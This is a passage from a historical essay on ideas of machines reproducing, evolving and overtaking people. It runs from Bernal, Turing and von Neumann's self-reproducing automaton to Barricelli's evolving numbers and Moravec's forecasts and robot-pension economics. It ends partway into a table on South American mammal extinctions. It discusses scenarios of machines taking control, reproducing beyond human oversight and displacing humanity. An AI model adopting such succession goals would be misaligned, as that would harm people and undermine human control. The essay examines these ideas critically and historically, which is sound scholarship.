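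Bernal wrote that if the two kinds of human could not share one world, the better organised would have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the new kind moved into space, the old could keep the Earth, perhaps as "a human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were in one. Unlike Butler's domesticated people, who worked for the machines, they would be useful only for observation and experiment, and would depend on their keepers' curiosity and perhaps a little reverence.

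Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening. He argued for it partly by analogy (more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it) and partly from a forecast that scientific institutions would gradually become the government of a future Soviet state. Neither argument justifies a probability, so the figure mostly shows how seriously he took the idea.

### Whether the successors are heirs

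Something of humanity survives in Bernal's scheme, because the new beings start out as people and keep, as he put it, all of the spirit of the old life and none of its substance. Campbell's machines have no human parts, but Roal, one of the last two men, calls them the children of men, as Hans Moravec would half a century later. Roal finds comfort in this. He says humanity was always a parasite, living first on plants and then on food its machines made, and that the machines will advance faster without it. The machines promise to complete the dreams of the race that made them.

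Even in this consoling version, the succession nearly goes wrong. To defeat the invaders, a machine called F-2 creates a being of pure energy, which says it can exist alone and attacks its maker. F-2 survives because it still controls a power plant strong enough to destroy the being. F-2 then makes a second one, which turns out to be benevolent, though Campbell doesn't explain why the two differ.

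In Eliot's chapter, Theophrastus imagines a planet full of unconscious machines whose activities are as complicated as human speech, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". He reasons from the view that consciousness is an "idle parasite", a by-product of physical processes that would go on just as well without it. If so, selection would not preserve it, and machines that lack it could do everything better than people without experiencing any of it. If consciousness does help people to think and act, machines might need it too, or they might manage the same tasks in some other way. A victory of machines over people would not show which of these possibilities was true. When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, Theophrastus disowns them and says that nobody really holds them, comparing them to walking on one's head for show.

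## Machines that reproduce and evolve in theory and in the computer, 1948 to 1963

In 1951 the English mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out in the 1930s what a general-purpose computing machine could do, prepared a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* argued that machines could learn to think. Turing expected intellectuals to oppose attempts to build such machines for fear of losing their jobs. Because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he wrote, people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

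Turing's machines overtake people by lasting longer and thinking better, so they do not need offspring. Butler expected machines to improve by descent, but his argument had two gaps. His machines could reproduce only with human help, as clover reproduces with the help of bees. He also did not explain how a machine could pass a change on to its offspring unless a person noticed the change and copied it. Marshall supposed in 1867 that his machine "might make others like itself", but he gave no design for one that could.

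### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann closed both gaps in theory. His lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, given at the California Institute of Technology in September 1948, begins its discussion of reproduction with a puzzle. Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. But a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it and the equipment to carry out that description. It should therefore be more complicated than anything it makes, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

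To solve the puzzle, von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers. A machine in the reservoir has three components:

1. The constructor, A, takes a written description of any machine, collects the parts and builds it.
2. The copier, B, takes a description and makes a second one exactly like it, without acting on what it says.
3. The controller, C, has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

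Von Neumann called A, B and C together D, and he called D with its own description inserted E. When E runs, A builds a new D from the description, B copies the description, and C inserts the copy into the new D, which makes a second E.

A machine can reproduce itself from a description without also needing a description of that description, and so on forever. In von Neumann's design, the description covers only D, which is complete before anyone describes it. The description only needs to be copied, just as a photocopier can copy a recipe without a second recipe for making the first. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, identifies this double use of the description, as instructions and as an object to copy, as the fundamental feature of the design.

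The double use also makes changes heritable. Suppose the description covers D and also some extra device F, such as a tool for making bolts. E will then reproduce itself and make a bolt tool each time. If an accident alters the part of the description that covers F, the constructor will build the altered tool, the copier will copy the altered text, and every later generation will make the altered tool too. An accident in the part that covers D will usually end the line, because it is likely to spoil the equipment for building or copying. A dent in the machine's casing would not be inherited, since the constructor works from the description.

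Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because a natural gene probably holds only general cues and not a complete description of the organism.

If altered tools help some machines collect parts faster than others, the machines also differ in fitness, and all of Lewontin's conditions hold without a breeder. The descendants can also become more complicated, because the constructor can build something larger than itself if given a long enough description. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, wrote in 1979 that biology since 1948 had tended to confirm this picture. As organisms evolve to be more complex, their basic biochemical machinery stays the same and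 their genetic instructions get longer.

All this depends on a machine that can already carry out any description it receives. Von Neumann thought simpler machines could probably make only things simpler than themselves. He concluded that complication degenerates below some minimum level, but can sustain itself and even increase above it. He did not prove that simple machines must degenerate, or say in the lecture where the threshold lies. Crystals are simple and make more crystal, but according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered that kind of self-replication trivial and was looking for the least complexity that would allow evolution through inherited variation.

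The threshold matters for Butler's argument because he expected machines to gradually gain the ability to reproduce, as owners paid for one improvement after another. On von Neumann's account, better looms bring a factory no nearer to reproducing itself until some part of it can read plans for the whole factory and carry them out. Small improvements might still lead to such a factory if each step towards a general-purpose constructor were profitable, but the last step would change far more than the earlier ones.

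Von Neumann was interested in building machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw reproduction and evolution as a means to that. His scheme left out fuel, energy and repair. Butler had compared people's role in reproducing machines to the bumblebee's role in pollinating clover, and von Neumann's machine needed no such helper only because he assumed a reservoir full of parts. In reality, somebody has to mine the ore, smelt it and make the parts, which takes much of an industrial economy, and in 1948 people did most of that work.

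Von Neumann later worked out a detailed design for a machine made of squares on a grid, each in one of a small number of states. One machine and its description would have taken up about 200,000 squares, far more than any computer of the time could handle. He died in 1957, and nobody ran the design, even in simplified form, until the 1990s.

### Numbers that need each other

By then Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993) had made simpler things evolve on the computer that von Neumann's group had built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Born in Rome to an Italian father and a Norwegian mother, he had lectured in physics at the University of Oslo. He arrived in Princeton in January 1953 and worked at night, when the computer was not running defence calculations.

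Von Neumann had asked how something could reproduce when its parts cannot, whereas Barricelli started with elements that already reproduce and asked what else evolution requires. In Barricelli's *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), the elements are whole numbers in a row of squares. In the simplest version, which he could work out by hand on squared paper, each number puts two copies of itself in the next row. One goes directly below it, and the other goes as many squares to the right of that as the number's value, or to the left if the number is negative. When two numbers land on the same square, a rule replaces them with a new number, which serves as a mutation.

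These numbers show variation and inheritance, and some spread better than others. As Barricelli expected, the fitter ones took over and the others disappeared. But he pointed out that "the numbers of fig. 1 will never become anything more complex than plain numbers", however many mutations occur. Selection can make some members of a population more common without producing anything more complex, so a forecast that machines will evolve into something formidable needs more than Lewontin's conditions.

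Barricelli took the missing ingredient from symbiogenesis, the theory that complex organisms arose through the lasting union of simpler ones. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky had introduced it in 1909. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and an alga. Barricelli thought that genes had once been independent, virus-like organisms. A gene with only two forms can hardly evolve, but a union of 300 such genes has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

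He therefore changed the rules so that numbers could multiply only by interacting with each other. A number now moves along the row by as many squares as its value and leaves nothing behind. If the square it moves to held a different number in the previous generation, a second copy of the moving number goes as many squares from the starting square as that other number's value.

Suppose a 3 stands in square 10 and a 1 in square 13:

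| Generation | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | | | 1 | | | | | | |
| 1 | | 3 | | 3 | 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | | | 3 | | 3 | 1 | 3 | | | |
| 3 | | | | 3 | | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The 3 moves to square 13, which held the 1, so a second 3 appears one square to the right of where the first began. The 1 moves into an empty square and is not copied until generation 3, when it moves to a square that held one of the new 3s. By then there are four 3s and two 1s, and neither number could have multiplied alone.

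Barricelli found that such numbers settled into stable patterns that spread along the row and made copies of themselves. He called these patterns symbioorganisms. Most were several numbers long, and some could repair themselves with the help of damaged neighbours after he deleted many of their numbers at random.

Barricelli's numbers do not refute von Neumann's complexity threshold, even though they are simple and multiply, because they contain no means of copying themselves. The computer's program did the copying, and Barricelli's rules took the place of von Neumann's constructor and copier.

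### Parasites, crossing and stagnation

According to Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, Barricelli started a run at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, using numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of playing cards. The run used a row of 512 squares whose ends joined to form a circle. He continued the work on return visits in 1954 and 1956, and the longest runs lasted more than 5,000 generations.

Parasites appeared early in Barricelli's work. In one small experiment, a pattern of five numbers lost them one by one when it was alone, until none remained. Next to the pattern (1, −1), it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its neighbour. Runs often ended when a parasite wiped out its host and then died out too. George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) describes parasites consisting of a single number, which overwhelmed larger patterns by reproducing several times per generation. Barricelli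 changed the rules so that they could reproduce only once per generation, and some of them could then become harmless or even useful parts of larger patterns.

Patterns could also exchange parts, which Barricelli called crossing. When (9, −11, 1, −7) met (5, −11, 1, −3), they produced (5, −11, 1, −7), which is the second parent with its last number replaced by the first parent's. Mutations were much more common than crossing, but most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing. This fits a theory in which complexity comes from combining things that already work. It also depends on his rules, under which an exchange takes numbers from patterns that have already survived, while a collision inserts an untested number.

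Barricelli's biggest difficulty was that one simple variety usually filled the whole row within a few hundred generations. Its numbers then never collided in a way that produced a mutation, so nothing changed again. At other times the row ended in permanent disorder, in which new patterns occasionally formed but quickly broke up. He tried other mutation rules, but they did not solve the problem.

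Barricelli succeeded when he varied conditions across the simulated world. He applied different mutation rules in different parts of the row, ran several rows side by side with slightly different reproduction rules, and swapped 50 to 100 consecutive numbers between two of them every 200 or 500 generations. If one row stagnated, the new numbers could start it changing again. He admitted that he did not fully understand why this worked, and when he later tried the method with other combinations of rules, it failed more often than not.

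In a 1956 run, a species whose numbers were all multiples of 3 nearly vanished when its row fell into disorder around generation 1,100. It either survived in one region or returned from another row. Over the next several hundred generations, mutations replaced each of its original numbers several times. Some time after generation 1,800 it settled into a pattern that repeated every 72 squares, then evolved more slowly until Barricelli ended the experiment at generation 5,000. Only about seven repeats of the pattern fit into 512 squares, so a lack of room may have slowed its evolution. Barricelli saw no reason in principle why a larger world could not produce something as complex as living things, but his results do not show that one would.

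He did show that the later patterns competed better. He put the pattern from generation 1,800 in one part of a row and its descendant from generation 5,000 in the rest, and the older one disappeared within 27 generations. In the main experiment, a mixed species, formed when the dominant pattern joined with a different one, survived for a long time but disappeared after generation 4,000. All the patterns shared the same 512 squares, much as Gause's *Paramecium* shared the same ration of bacteria, and one lineage eventually occupied them all.

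These contests took place under the rules that had shaped the winner. Von Neumann held that nobody can call an automaton good or bad without specifying its surroundings, and a pattern that wins in one row might lose in another. Even so, Barricelli's runs, carried out on numbers inside a machine, met all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Barricelli wrote the rules and reset them when a run went wrong, but nobody picked the winners in the way people choose among pipes, watches and steam engines.

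Because only one lineage survived, Barricelli suggested that new kinds of life may never appear on Earth now, since existing life would destroy them at once, even if they would form easily on an empty planet. Any machine that had to evolve from scratch in a world full of efficient organisms would face the same difficulty. Butler's machines avoid it because people shelter, fuel and repair them until they are good enough to be worth keeping.

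Few people noticed any of this. The first report, Barricelli's *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, came out in 1954 in an Italian journal that closed ten years later, and an English translation appeared only in October 2026. Taylor and Bianchi (2026) write in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"* that, to the best of their knowledge, the 1954 report was the first publication on experiments in computational evolution. Taylor also rewrote the program in a modern computer language to reproduce the figures (Taylor 2026, *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*).

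### Playing for a square

Barricelli's patterns were good only at filling squares, and he next asked whether selection could make them good at a task. In 1959 and 1960 he used an IBM 704 computer at New York University to make the patterns play Tac Tix, a game in which two players take turns removing counters from a square board. When two numbers tried to enter the same square, the patterns they belonged to played a game and the winner took the square. The program read sixteen consecutive numbers in each pattern as that pattern's strategy. These numbers were both copied and acted on, as in von Neumann's design.

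Barricelli published the results in 1963. Over 2,300 generations, the quality of play improved by a small but significant amount. Most of the patterns must have played very badly, because *From Idea to Reality* describes the improvement as a rise in the share that played with any skill at all. The results varied from run to run. In one run, a parasite that never learned to play well relied on its host to win games and carry it to new hosts, and this stopped the host from improving further.

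Barricelli drew large conclusions from this modest result. He wrote that symbioorganisms given a chance to act on "a set of pawns or toy bricks of some ..." would learn to use these objects in ways that helped them survive, and that this tendency was the key to the origin of complex organs. The media theorist Alexander Galloway objected in 2012 that the game was fixed in advance, so it could not change along with the players. Barricelli had apparently seen the problem himself. In 1987, at 75, he suggested that a future programmer should let patterns evolve structures like cell membranes to control their surroundings under the ordinary rules of their world, without a special game.

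Even the best Tac Tix player among Barricelli's numbers could change only the contents of a computer's memory, and it depended on people to run and repair the IBM 704. Von Neumann's machine could have acted on the physical world, but only in a reservoir that someone else had filled with parts. A machine that evolved like Barricelli's numbers and built copies of itself like von Neumann's automaton would need energy and materials, and people would need some reason to let it have them.

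In 1953, the year of Barricelli's first runs, the American writer Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" imagined a reason for people to let machines reproduce unsupervised. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, summarises the plot. The West is losing a long war with the East and builds killer robots that can repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so people leave them to reproduce alone, and they begin to design their own offspring. Dick's robots are more violent than anything in Butler, but people give up control of them because they would otherwise lose to a competitor, which is also why Butler's manufacturer buys a better machine.

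## Moravec's forecast of when machines would overtake people, 1978 to 1999

Neither von Neumann nor Barricelli tried to predict when machines would overtake people. The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke came a little closer to doing so in *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), an essay for *Playboy*. He argued that intelligent machines would improve themselves, with each generation lasting perhaps a few months. He wrote that long before the late twenty-first century, even a highly talented man would find his abilities as hard to sell as his muscle power. He thought gardeners, fishermen and construction workers would keep their jobs longest because no two of their tasks are quite alike, though he expected trained apes to compete with them.

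Clarke offered no calculation, but Hans Moravec did. Moravec spent the 1970s at Stanford University teaching a wheeled robot to steer round obstacles using a television camera. His program needed several minutes of computing for each picture, and he concluded that the computers were too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead.

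### Culture as a second kind of heredity

Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that culture and technology evolve far faster than DNA, and that societies compete as organisms do. In space, where a machine can run on sunlight and a person needs a pressurised cabin, the communities with the most machines per person would grow fastest. The ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe. This argument depends only on machines multiplying faster than people, so it shows that people's share of the total would shrink but doesn't show that their numbers would fall.

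Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) used the Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's theory of genetic takeover as a biological model for the argument. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of references to the theory, places the discussion on pages 3 and 4 of the book. Moravec had already made the theory the theme of a conference talk in 1987.

To explain how life began, Cairns-Smith proposed that the first genes were crystals of clay, since nucleic acids such as DNA seem too complicated to have formed by themselves on a lifeless planet. *Genetic Takeover* (2000), a web page that reproduces his summary, describes the chemistry. A clay crystal grows in layers, and each new layer repeats the irregularities of the one below, so the pattern can carry information. Some patterns would spread better than others. Some would also speed up chemical reactions on the crystal's surface, and a pattern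 that produced a protective organic coating would have an advantage. Over many generations the clay would produce more elaborate organic molecules, until some could copy themselves. The organism would then have two sets of genes, and the organic set would gradually take control until the clay was unnecessary.

The organic genes only needed an organism that the clay already maintained, and they never had to translate the information in the clay. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffold that builders use to put up an arch and then remove.

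Moravec thought that humanity had reached the middle stage, in which people inherit DNA from their parents and culture from other minds, through example, language, books and lately machines. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec judged that the cultural part already held far more information. Genes build the brains that culture needs, as the clay built the first organic molecules. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec wrote in *Mind Children*, culture could pass from machine to machine and "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Machines would then no longer depend on people to reproduce, a dependence Butler had compared to that of clover on bees.

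Some scientists share part of this premise. *Nautilus* reported on a paper in which the economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood argue that culture has overtaken genes as the leading force in human evolution. But their claim is about how people adapt, and a culture that changes people faster than genes do still needs people to sustain it.

The evidence for the original takeover is weak. In a passage that Tyler quotes, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry accepted that clay crystals multiply but found no convincing evidence of heredity in them. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* (2023) reports no experimental support for the scenario, and mentions one apparent confirmation that other researchers could not replicate. More biologists accept a later takeover, in which DNA replaced the related molecule RNA. *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*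 (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2015) describes a computer simulation of this change. DNA could gain a foothold among the RNA, but the change was unstable and did not spread until the researchers altered some of the model's parameters.

A carrier of heredity can probably displace the one that produced it, but the replacement may remain incomplete. Mitochondria, which supply human cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the cell nucleus or disappeared, yet they have kept a few for more than a billion years. Moravec turned to engineering to estimate how long a takeover by machines would take, because biology provides no such estimate.

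### The arithmetic of the brain

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power starts with the retina, the part of the human nervous system that scientists understood best. Its circuits detect edges and motion. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article for *Scientific American* in 1999, reckoned that they do this for about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

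1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

He then multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina. In *Mind Children* he compared the numbers of neurons, got a factor of about 10,000, and put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second. A decade later he compared volume or weight instead, because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. The retina's processing tissue weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500, a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up to reach 100 trillion operations a second. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain computes much as the retina does, and that a computer needs to match only what the tissue does, without imitating each cell.

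Moravec calculated that computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which means doubling every two years. The computers that AI researchers used in the 1980s ran at about one million operations a second. Reaching ten trillion would take a ten-millionfold improvement, or about 47 years at that rate. The date is not very sensitive to errors in the brain estimate. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date slips by less than seven years, and even a thousandfold underestimate delays it by only twenty.

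His dates nevertheless moved a good deal, as Moravec (2004) recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution*:

| Forecast made | Computing needed to match the brain | Kind of machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations a second | project on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme | about 1984 |
| 1978 | about a million times a typical AI computer | million-dollar computer | about 1988 |
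| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion operations a second | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |

The first two forecast dates passed without such a machine. Nobody funded an Apollo programme in AI, and researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS from the mid-1950s until about 1990, even as the price of that speed fell from around a million dollars to tens of thousands. In the 1990s costs fell faster and researchers' machines sped up, so in his last forecast Moravec could require ten times the computing at a tenth of the price without moving the date much.

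In his 1998 book *Robot*, Moravec held that growth in computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. That year, he and the economist Robin Hanson discussed whose computers matter (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a laboratory could speed it up by firing most of its staff and giving supercomputers to the rest. Faster hardware makes good programs easier to find, but people or machines still have to find them.

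### Minds from the bottom up

Moravec expected seeing and moving to be the hard part. In the early 1970s, AI programs proved theorems about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, yet roboticists could build only a complex, unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

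He explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has organised large parts of the brain for them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, though this was not obvious while they had no competitors. Arithmetic is the extreme case. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century calculating π to 707 digits and went wrong after the 527th, but in 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. In 1991 Moravec rated average computers a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and common sense.

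He concluded that researchers who had tried to program reasoning directly had been "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", as he told Hanson. He thought the unconscious part had to come first. Robots that moved around the physical world would gain abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order that animals did, and a reasoning program would be added last. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that can run many different programs, as a personal computer does. The 1999 article kept the four generations but raised their computing power.

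| Generation | Dates (1993) | Computing power (1993) | Computing power (1999) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS, reptile | 5,000 MIPS, lizard | carries out fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS, mammal | 100,000 MIPS, mouse | learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS, primate | 5 million MIPS, monkey | rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
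| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million MIPS, human | 100 million MIPS, human | reasons and plans |

Moravec illustrated the stages with a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow on the cabinet every time, until its owner moves it or the manufacturer sends new software. A second-generation robot has several ways to do each step, and every collision makes it less likely to choose the same way again, so it eventually chops with the other hand. A third-generation robot practices the recipe many times in a simulation, so it hits the cabinet only there. The fourth generation could turn a general instruction such as "earn a living" into a detailed plan and carry it out.

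The 1993 figures are inconsistent. Ten trillion operations a second is 10 million MIPS, so the "human-class" robot had less than a third of the power Moravec assigned to a human brain. The 1999 article removed the discrepancy and dated the fourth generation of robots to 2040. Moravec was sure that these robots would outperform people in every kind of work and that people would then live in comfortable retirement.

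### The forecasts in 2026

The hardware arrived about when Moravec predicted. In 2017 the chip company Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that could perform about 11 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That was three years before the earlier of his two dates for a $10,000 machine. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, which performs about 105 trillion operations a second and cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. These prices exclude the rest of the computer, and a graphics card reaches such speeds only when it does the same calculation on many numbers at once.

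Reasoning came earlier than Moravec forecast. In 1993 he expected programs to be "quite superhuman" at it by about 2033. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

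Moravec had expected something similar, but he thought that supercomputers in 2025 would take a goal, such as assembling a robot from a design, and use theorem provers to work out a program for it. The systems of 2026 learned mainly from enormous quantities of text, and programs that handle formal proofs often checked their work. Without first operating in the physical world, machines acquired much of the common sense that Moravec found missing in 1991, when a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

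So his claim that minds would grow from robots upward has failed, at least for reasoning and language. Robotics researchers have even built on models that learned language first. To make RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further to control a robot arm.

His claim that reasoning is easier than perception has held up better, since machines prove theorems that mathematicians could not and still struggle with housework. But their reasoning has taken a lot of computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. At 100 trillion operations a second, Moravec's estimate for the brain, that many would take about 32,000 years, and a tenth of them over 3,000 years. However, Moravec was estimating the computation needed to run a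 mind, and learning may need far more.

Driverless cars came late, though they now work. Moravec was encouraged by Navlab V, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle that crossed the United States in October 1995 and steered itself more than 95% of the way with a 25-MIPS laptop, but automating the last few per cent took decades. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week and that, by the company's analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Moravec had described a similar problem in 1999 in much simpler robots, which lost their way when they met a blocked corridor.

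Moravec also thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he estimated to be the power of a guppy's brain, would be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. Nvidia rates Drive Orin, a chip that carmakers use for driver assistance, at 254 trillion simple operations a second, about 250,000 times his figure for a guppy and more than twice his figure for a human. Many of the cars that use it still need a human driver to pay attention.

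Household robots are furthest behind Moravec's forecast. He correctly expected the mass market to begin with small vacuum cleaners that find their own way around, and the American company iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002. He then expected sales to pay for better robots with arms, and by 2010 for person-sized machines that could do almost any simple chore. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot, NEO, at $20,000. The company planned to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

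In 1999 Moravec said he would be proved wrong if there were skills that robots still could not master once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Housework now looks like such a skill. He thought this would point to some ability that brains have and computers lack, but there are more ordinary explanations. His estimate of the brain's computing power may be much too low, as the driving chip suggests. Robots may also lack material to learn from, because nobody has recorded human hands at work on anything like the scale of the writing on the internet.

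The order in which these abilities arrived affects the takeover that Moravec predicted in 1988, which requires machines to improve, maintain and reproduce themselves. Machines have progressed furthest in improving themselves. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Maintenance and reproduction require physical work as well as software, and people still build the chip factories and data centres, lay the power cables and replace failed parts. Much of this is the kind of varied manual work that Clarke expected people to keep longest.

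## Moravec's robot economy and the retirement of the human race, 1993 to 1999

Moravec expected robots to take over varied manual work too, and people would then need something other than wages to live on. He proposed an answer in *The Age of Robots*, the 1993 essay that also described his four generations of robots, and returned to the subject in *Robot* (1998). The essay divides the future into a short run beginning in the early 2000s, a medium run around 2050 and a long run from 2100 onwards.

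### Money that does not come back

Moravec began with the industrial revolution, when factories ruined people who worked at home and millions competed for too few jobs tending machines. Shorter hours eventually created a need for more workers and raised their pay. He thought shorter hours would not solve the problem once robots were cheap and capable, because the working day would have to shrink almost to nothing to keep everyone employed.

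People might instead work to amuse each other while robots grew the food and made the goods. Moravec saw a problem with this, because barbers and musicians can buy food only if farmers and factory workers spend some of their income on haircuts and concerts. Suppose ten farmers feed a village of a hundred people. The other ninety earn their food money by selling services to the farmers, directly or indirectly. If robots then do the farming and one person owns all the farms, that person collects everything the village spends on food, and 99 people compete to sell services to one customer. Robots don't buy services, so money piles up in the robot industries and becomes scarce everywhere else. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy.

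Owners would prevent that extreme. A firm can replace its workers, but under present law its owners keep their share until they sell it. They would go on spending their profits on services. Moravec compared the result to feudal society, with robots as the serfs, shareholders as the lords and everyone else as townspeople who live by serving the lords. He doubted that a majority with votes and free time would put up with this.

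He considered two ways to change it. In the early 1980s James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec's own plan used Social Security, the American public pension. He expected the government to subsidise it from general taxes once there were too few workers to support the retired. Taxes on robot industries could then pay for pensions, and the retirement age could gradually fall to zero.

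In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from about the same time, Moravec said that the system would first retire workers whom automation had shut out of the job market, starting with the oldest. Despite his free-market reflexes, he called redistribution "the only answer", because urging people to work harder was pointless when even the best of them could not compete with the machines. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

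People could sell their shares under Albus's plan and end up with nothing, a risk that a pension avoids. But a pension lasts only as long as somebody can make the robot firms pay for it.

### A market without taxes

In *Robot*, Moravec wrote that in a completely free market "superior robots would surely affect humans as North American placentals affected South American marsupials". Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, raising the price of all three beyond human reach. People would be unable to afford the necessities of life and would be "squeezed out of existence". Joy (2000) quoted the passage as a warning in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*.

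The robot firms in this passage bid for land and electricity to outgrow one another, not to harm people, but people go hungry because they need the same things. Suppose someone has a fixed income of $100 a day and spends $10 of it on food, shelter and heat. If the bidding doubles the cost of these necessities every ten years, paying for them will use up the whole income after about 33 years. Landowners would gain from the rising prices, but people on fixed incomes would not, so Moravec's pension would have to grow with the robot economy.

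The 1993 essay predicts almost the opposite, a collapse in the prices of basic goods. The two forecasts assume different customers. In the essay only people buy the finished goods, so the goods pile up when people lose their incomes. In the book robot firms buy land, energy and materials for their own growth. The book's version is more plausible if firms have to grow to survive, because a firm has no reason to fill a warehouse with food that nobody can buy when another firm would pay for the land and energy needed to grow it.

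### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec's comparison refers to the Great American Biotic Interchange. In his account, sea separated North and South America ten million years ago, and South America had marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. Then the Isthmus of Panama rose. Northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

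This account is wrong about the animals and the timing. South America's opossums were marsupials, and its main mammalian predators, the sparassodonts, were close relatives of marsupials. But its native hoofed animals, sloths and armadillos were placentals, like the newcomers. In *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gathered evidence from 87 studies and concluded that animals and plants began to cross about 23 million years ago, and crossed continuously from about 15 million years ago. The land bridge was not complete until about three million years ago.

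Some of the largest native mammals also lasted far longer than Moravec's account allows. Megatherium, a giant ground sloth, and Toxodon, a heavy hoofed animal, died out between about 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, according to *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* (2026). By then their lineages had lived alongside northern mammals for more than two million years. Researchers still disagree about whether human activity, a changing climate or both killed them.

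Earlier palaeontologists had also proposed that northern mammals outcompeted southern ones, so Moravec was repeating a respectable view. The evidence against it has grown since he wrote. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, asked why northern mammals did so much better in South America than southern mammals did in North America. They used nearly 20,000 fossil records to estimate how often genera (groups of closely related species) crossed between the continents and how often they died out. Their statistical method allows for the richer northern fossil record. The table gives their average estimates as events per genus per million years.

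| Period (million years ago) | Crossings from north to south | Extinctions of southern natives | Extinctions of northern natives |
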